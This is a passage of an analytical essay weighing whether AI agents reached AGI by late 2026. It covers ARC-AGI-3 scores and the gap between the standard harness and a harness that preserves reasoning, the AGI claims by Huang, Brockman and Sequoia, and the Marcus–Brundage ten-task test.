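The claim about causes is only partly right. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models had no interpreter, yet those trained to reason could carry out many more steps in one turn than those that weren't. Models have also improved steadily at judging philosophical arguments, which doesn't require a formal checker.

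Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming in which models have no outside tools. This gives Marcus's explanation some support but doesn't establish it. Epoch AI notes that companies have not concentrated their training on this kind of test, and that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models.

It also matters whether a model uses a tool in training or during a task. A model trained with a checker that scores its attempts can learn a skill that it later uses without the checker. An agent that runs an interpreter during a task still depends on it, and would lose the ability if someone took the interpreter away. Marcus's argument covers both cases.

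Even that dependence on tools counts in favour of agents as a route to AGI, because better tools make agents more capable. An accountant is no less competent for using a spreadsheet. Marcus's point is a problem for the view that larger models alone will reach AGI, but it is compatible with the view that agents will.

His doubt about where the tools help is more serious. A code interpreter can't determine whether a research question is worth a year's work, and a harness can't verify that a manager promoted the right person. A commenter on Marcus's article adds that progress will slow once agents have all the tools they can use. That may be too pessimistic, since agents can write new tools themselves. But a new tool can only check something that somebody has defined, so the objection becomes the one about judgment.

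Researchers could test Marcus's claim that tools explain most of the progress by running old and new models in both old and new harnesses, on work that no program can check. His claim would be wrong if the new models did much better in either harness, and right if only the new harnesses helped, though agents would still have improved.

### How have the sceptics' predictions fared?

LeCun made the sceptics' clearest failed prediction. In January 2022 he told Fridman that no model trained on text, however large, would ever learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it, because no text explains this. By 2023, ChatGPT could answer such questions. LeCun later argued that small errors must ruin long answers, but this has also proved wrong for agents that notice and repair their mistakes.

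Marcus has done better with a more modest prediction. In May 2026 he guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 15.8% in July with a generous budget, so Mythos Preview would almost certainly have scored under 20%. He also warned, correctly, that very few exponential trends continue indefinitely, but he didn't say when this one would end, and METR still found exponential growth in time horizons six months later.

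Karpathy's ten-year forecast has nine years left, but he changed his view of coding agents within a few months. In 2025 Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and that by 2032 it could learn any office job as easily as a person.

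## Have today's agents already reached general intelligence?

Agents already met some loose definitions of AGI before the announcements of September 2026. They don't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The best evidence for claims of AGI comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, completed nearly all the levels in fewer moves than a typical player, but the test's designers do not regard this as proof of AGI.

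### Who says that AGI has arrived?

*2026*, an essay Sequoia Capital published early that year, calls agents that can work for hours without help "functionally AGI". Sequoia defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which takes knowledge, reasoning and repeated attempts. The essay's main example is a 31-minute task in which an agent looks for someone to manage a startup's relations with software developers. The agent finds that job titles reveal little, so it searches for popular conference speakers and drops those with inactive Twitter accounts. It notices that one of the remaining speakers has been posting less and may be unhappy at work, and drafts an email to her.

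Sequoia sets no threshold for how many things an agent must figure out or how often it must succeed. The example ends with the email, so we don't know whether the candidate was interested or whether the agent had missed someone better. Sequoia admits that agents still fail and is open about being an investor. It has invested in OpenAI and in Harvey, whose legal agents the essay presents as ready to hire, so it gains if customers agree.

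OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the model before it or the one after. HotNews.ro's *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”* reports that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares at the time. Investors would probably pay more for a company that had built AGI.

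On September 6, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited OpenAI's model Astra. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, and Huang promised 400,000 more. Nvidia therefore profits directly from enthusiasm about such models. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

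Huang had made similar claims before. In March he said AGI had been achieved, according to the headline of Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). If he was right, Astra can't have brought AGI about in September. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* reports that, on an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, he said AI had achieved AGI "for many tasks" but called such milestones "kind of senseless". He preferred to ask whether AI did useful work and generated "profitable tokens".

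The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Gary Marcus made the same complaint within hours of Huang's post. Their financial interest doesn't make their claims false, but nobody can check the claims without a definition.

Some people who don't sell chips or models have also argued that AGI is here, including in an essay in *Nature*. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to measure some of that flexibility.

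### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of the puzzle test that François Chollet created to measure how efficiently a system learns. In the earlier versions, the system had to work out a rule from a few solved examples and apply it to a new puzzle. The third version puts an agent into simple turn-based games, all of which people can solve, without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to try actions, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there.

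The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If people need h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, its score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a maximum of 1. An agent that takes 100 actions where people take 10 therefore gets 1%, which makes trying everything at random nearly worthless. Later levels count for more. When the test appeared in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best scores since then have risen quickly:

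| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

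The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released the results behind the December figures on December 4, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Scores from different months may not be strictly comparable. The Decoder describes the human standard at launch as the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median player who completed the level, an easier standard to match.

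By the median standard, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra saved actions by turning each game into a compact set of rules, written in its own shorthand, that recorded where objects were and which moves had to come next. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. This is some evidence that language models can form a working model of an unfamiliar world, though these worlds are small and the same action always has the same effect.

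### Does the credit belong to the model or the harness?

The 96% figure comes from the provider adapter, the harness in which Astra scored 99.9%, so it doesn't describe how Astra played in the standard harness. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

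A standard score of 62.7% could mean that an agent finished every level with about 26% more actions than people took, or that it played some levels perfectly and failed the rest. Either way, Astra's main difficulty seems to have been keeping track of its own work. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it was set to reason, but with the adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

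The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in treating the gap as a reason to discount the higher score. Other harnesses can contain such knowledge. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had built for the purpose, and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the skill came from the builders. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

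A person who forgot everything between moves except what was on a notepad would also play badly. An agent is a model plus a harness, so the higher score better measures what an agent can do. The lower score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the ranking is different. Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, although GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with the adapter. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which no model has yet done.

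### Why a perfect score is not proof

Before Astra's success, when ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Mastering the benchmark's games is one narrow kind of skill. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and nothing in them resembles an employer changing the goal halfway through a project.

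Another problem is that ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes within a game, but not the similar games it may have played in training. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes that experience into account, so the test measures only part of what he means by it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a reason to take this problem seriously. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored nearly four times the previous record. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, it did only about as well as Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

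This pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained on them, and it isn't direct evidence about Astra. Testing Astra on private games in a new format would help settle the question.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test whether AI can both apply existing ideas and create new ones. If most people also find creating new ideas hard, a low score will be weaker evidence against human-level intelligence than the March 2026 scores were.

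### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over more than 70 years. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. For two of the oldest proposals, Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. In the imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design.

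The list also includes the Coffee Test, suggested by Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Astra's scores on computer tasks are almost irrelevant to that test. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, also on the list, requires AI to do the jobs that people do for pay, and agents are still far from passing it.

The Society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of Huang's post, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof. Astra translated the proof into a form that a computer could check. Both results are evidence of what OpenAI can build, but only Astra's own abilities can support the claim about Astra.

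### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The list also includes ten tasks that Marcus chose with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence that AI is general. Agents would have to:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and the characters' motives
- do the same for a new novel
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
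- write short biographies without inventing facts
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs from a plain description
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little human help
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar with little human help
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize with little human help

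There seems to be no agreed count of successes for late 2026, so any number depends on who is judging. The evidence is strongest for converting proofs, which Astra did for Navier–Stokes. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, but its games are much simpler than commercial ones. The discoveries are harder to judge. OpenAI's model solved a famous problem, and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, but both results are in mathematics and the second involved a person.

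The code task requires reliability that is hard to demonstrate, because a program may contain a bug that nobody has found. The tasks on films, novels, biographies and legal briefs seem within reach, but one good brief doesn't show that an agent never invents a case. There is little evidence that AI has written a prize-worthy book or screenplay. An agent that failed those two tasks would have to succeed at all the others to reach eight.

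Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. The objection is fair, since hardly anyone could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel. An AI that completed eight of the tasks would be impressive evidence for AGI, but completing fewer is only weak evidence against it. Forrester also notes that Marcus had helped write a separate definition of AGI before he used the ten tasks in his reply to Huang.

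### Which definitions do agents meet?

Agents meet Sequoia's definition, because they can figure many things out. They probably also meet one from 2023, when Huang described AGI as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence. Models had passed many such tests before Astra, so September 2026 is not a turning point under either definition.

Today's agents don't meet the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, since the best agents tested in 2026 failed most freelance projects and fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. They are even further from meeting the definition used by the expert panel LEAP, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

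Agents now learn simple games as efficiently as people do, but nobody has shown that they can learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a new employee. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores what it learns in its parameters or in written notes, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. This is reasonable, and notes and preserved reasoning worked very well in ARC-AGI-3, though only within single games.

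DeepMind's "Competent AGI" starts at the level of the median skilled adult. Astra is far above that level in mathematics, but agents remain below it in work such as 3D modelling. Nobody appears to have compared Astra with a representative sample of adults on all ten faculties DeepMind lists, so whether it qualifies overall is untested.

Legg and Hutter's formula can't settle the question either, because no program can calculate it. Success in simple games like those of ARC-AGI-3 should still add to an agent's score under the formula.

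Legg's lower threshold, "Minimal AGI", requires only typical human abilities and is probably the serious definition closest to what agents can now do. But in late November, after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Legg was still forecasting its arrival, which implies that he didn't think any agent had reached it yet.
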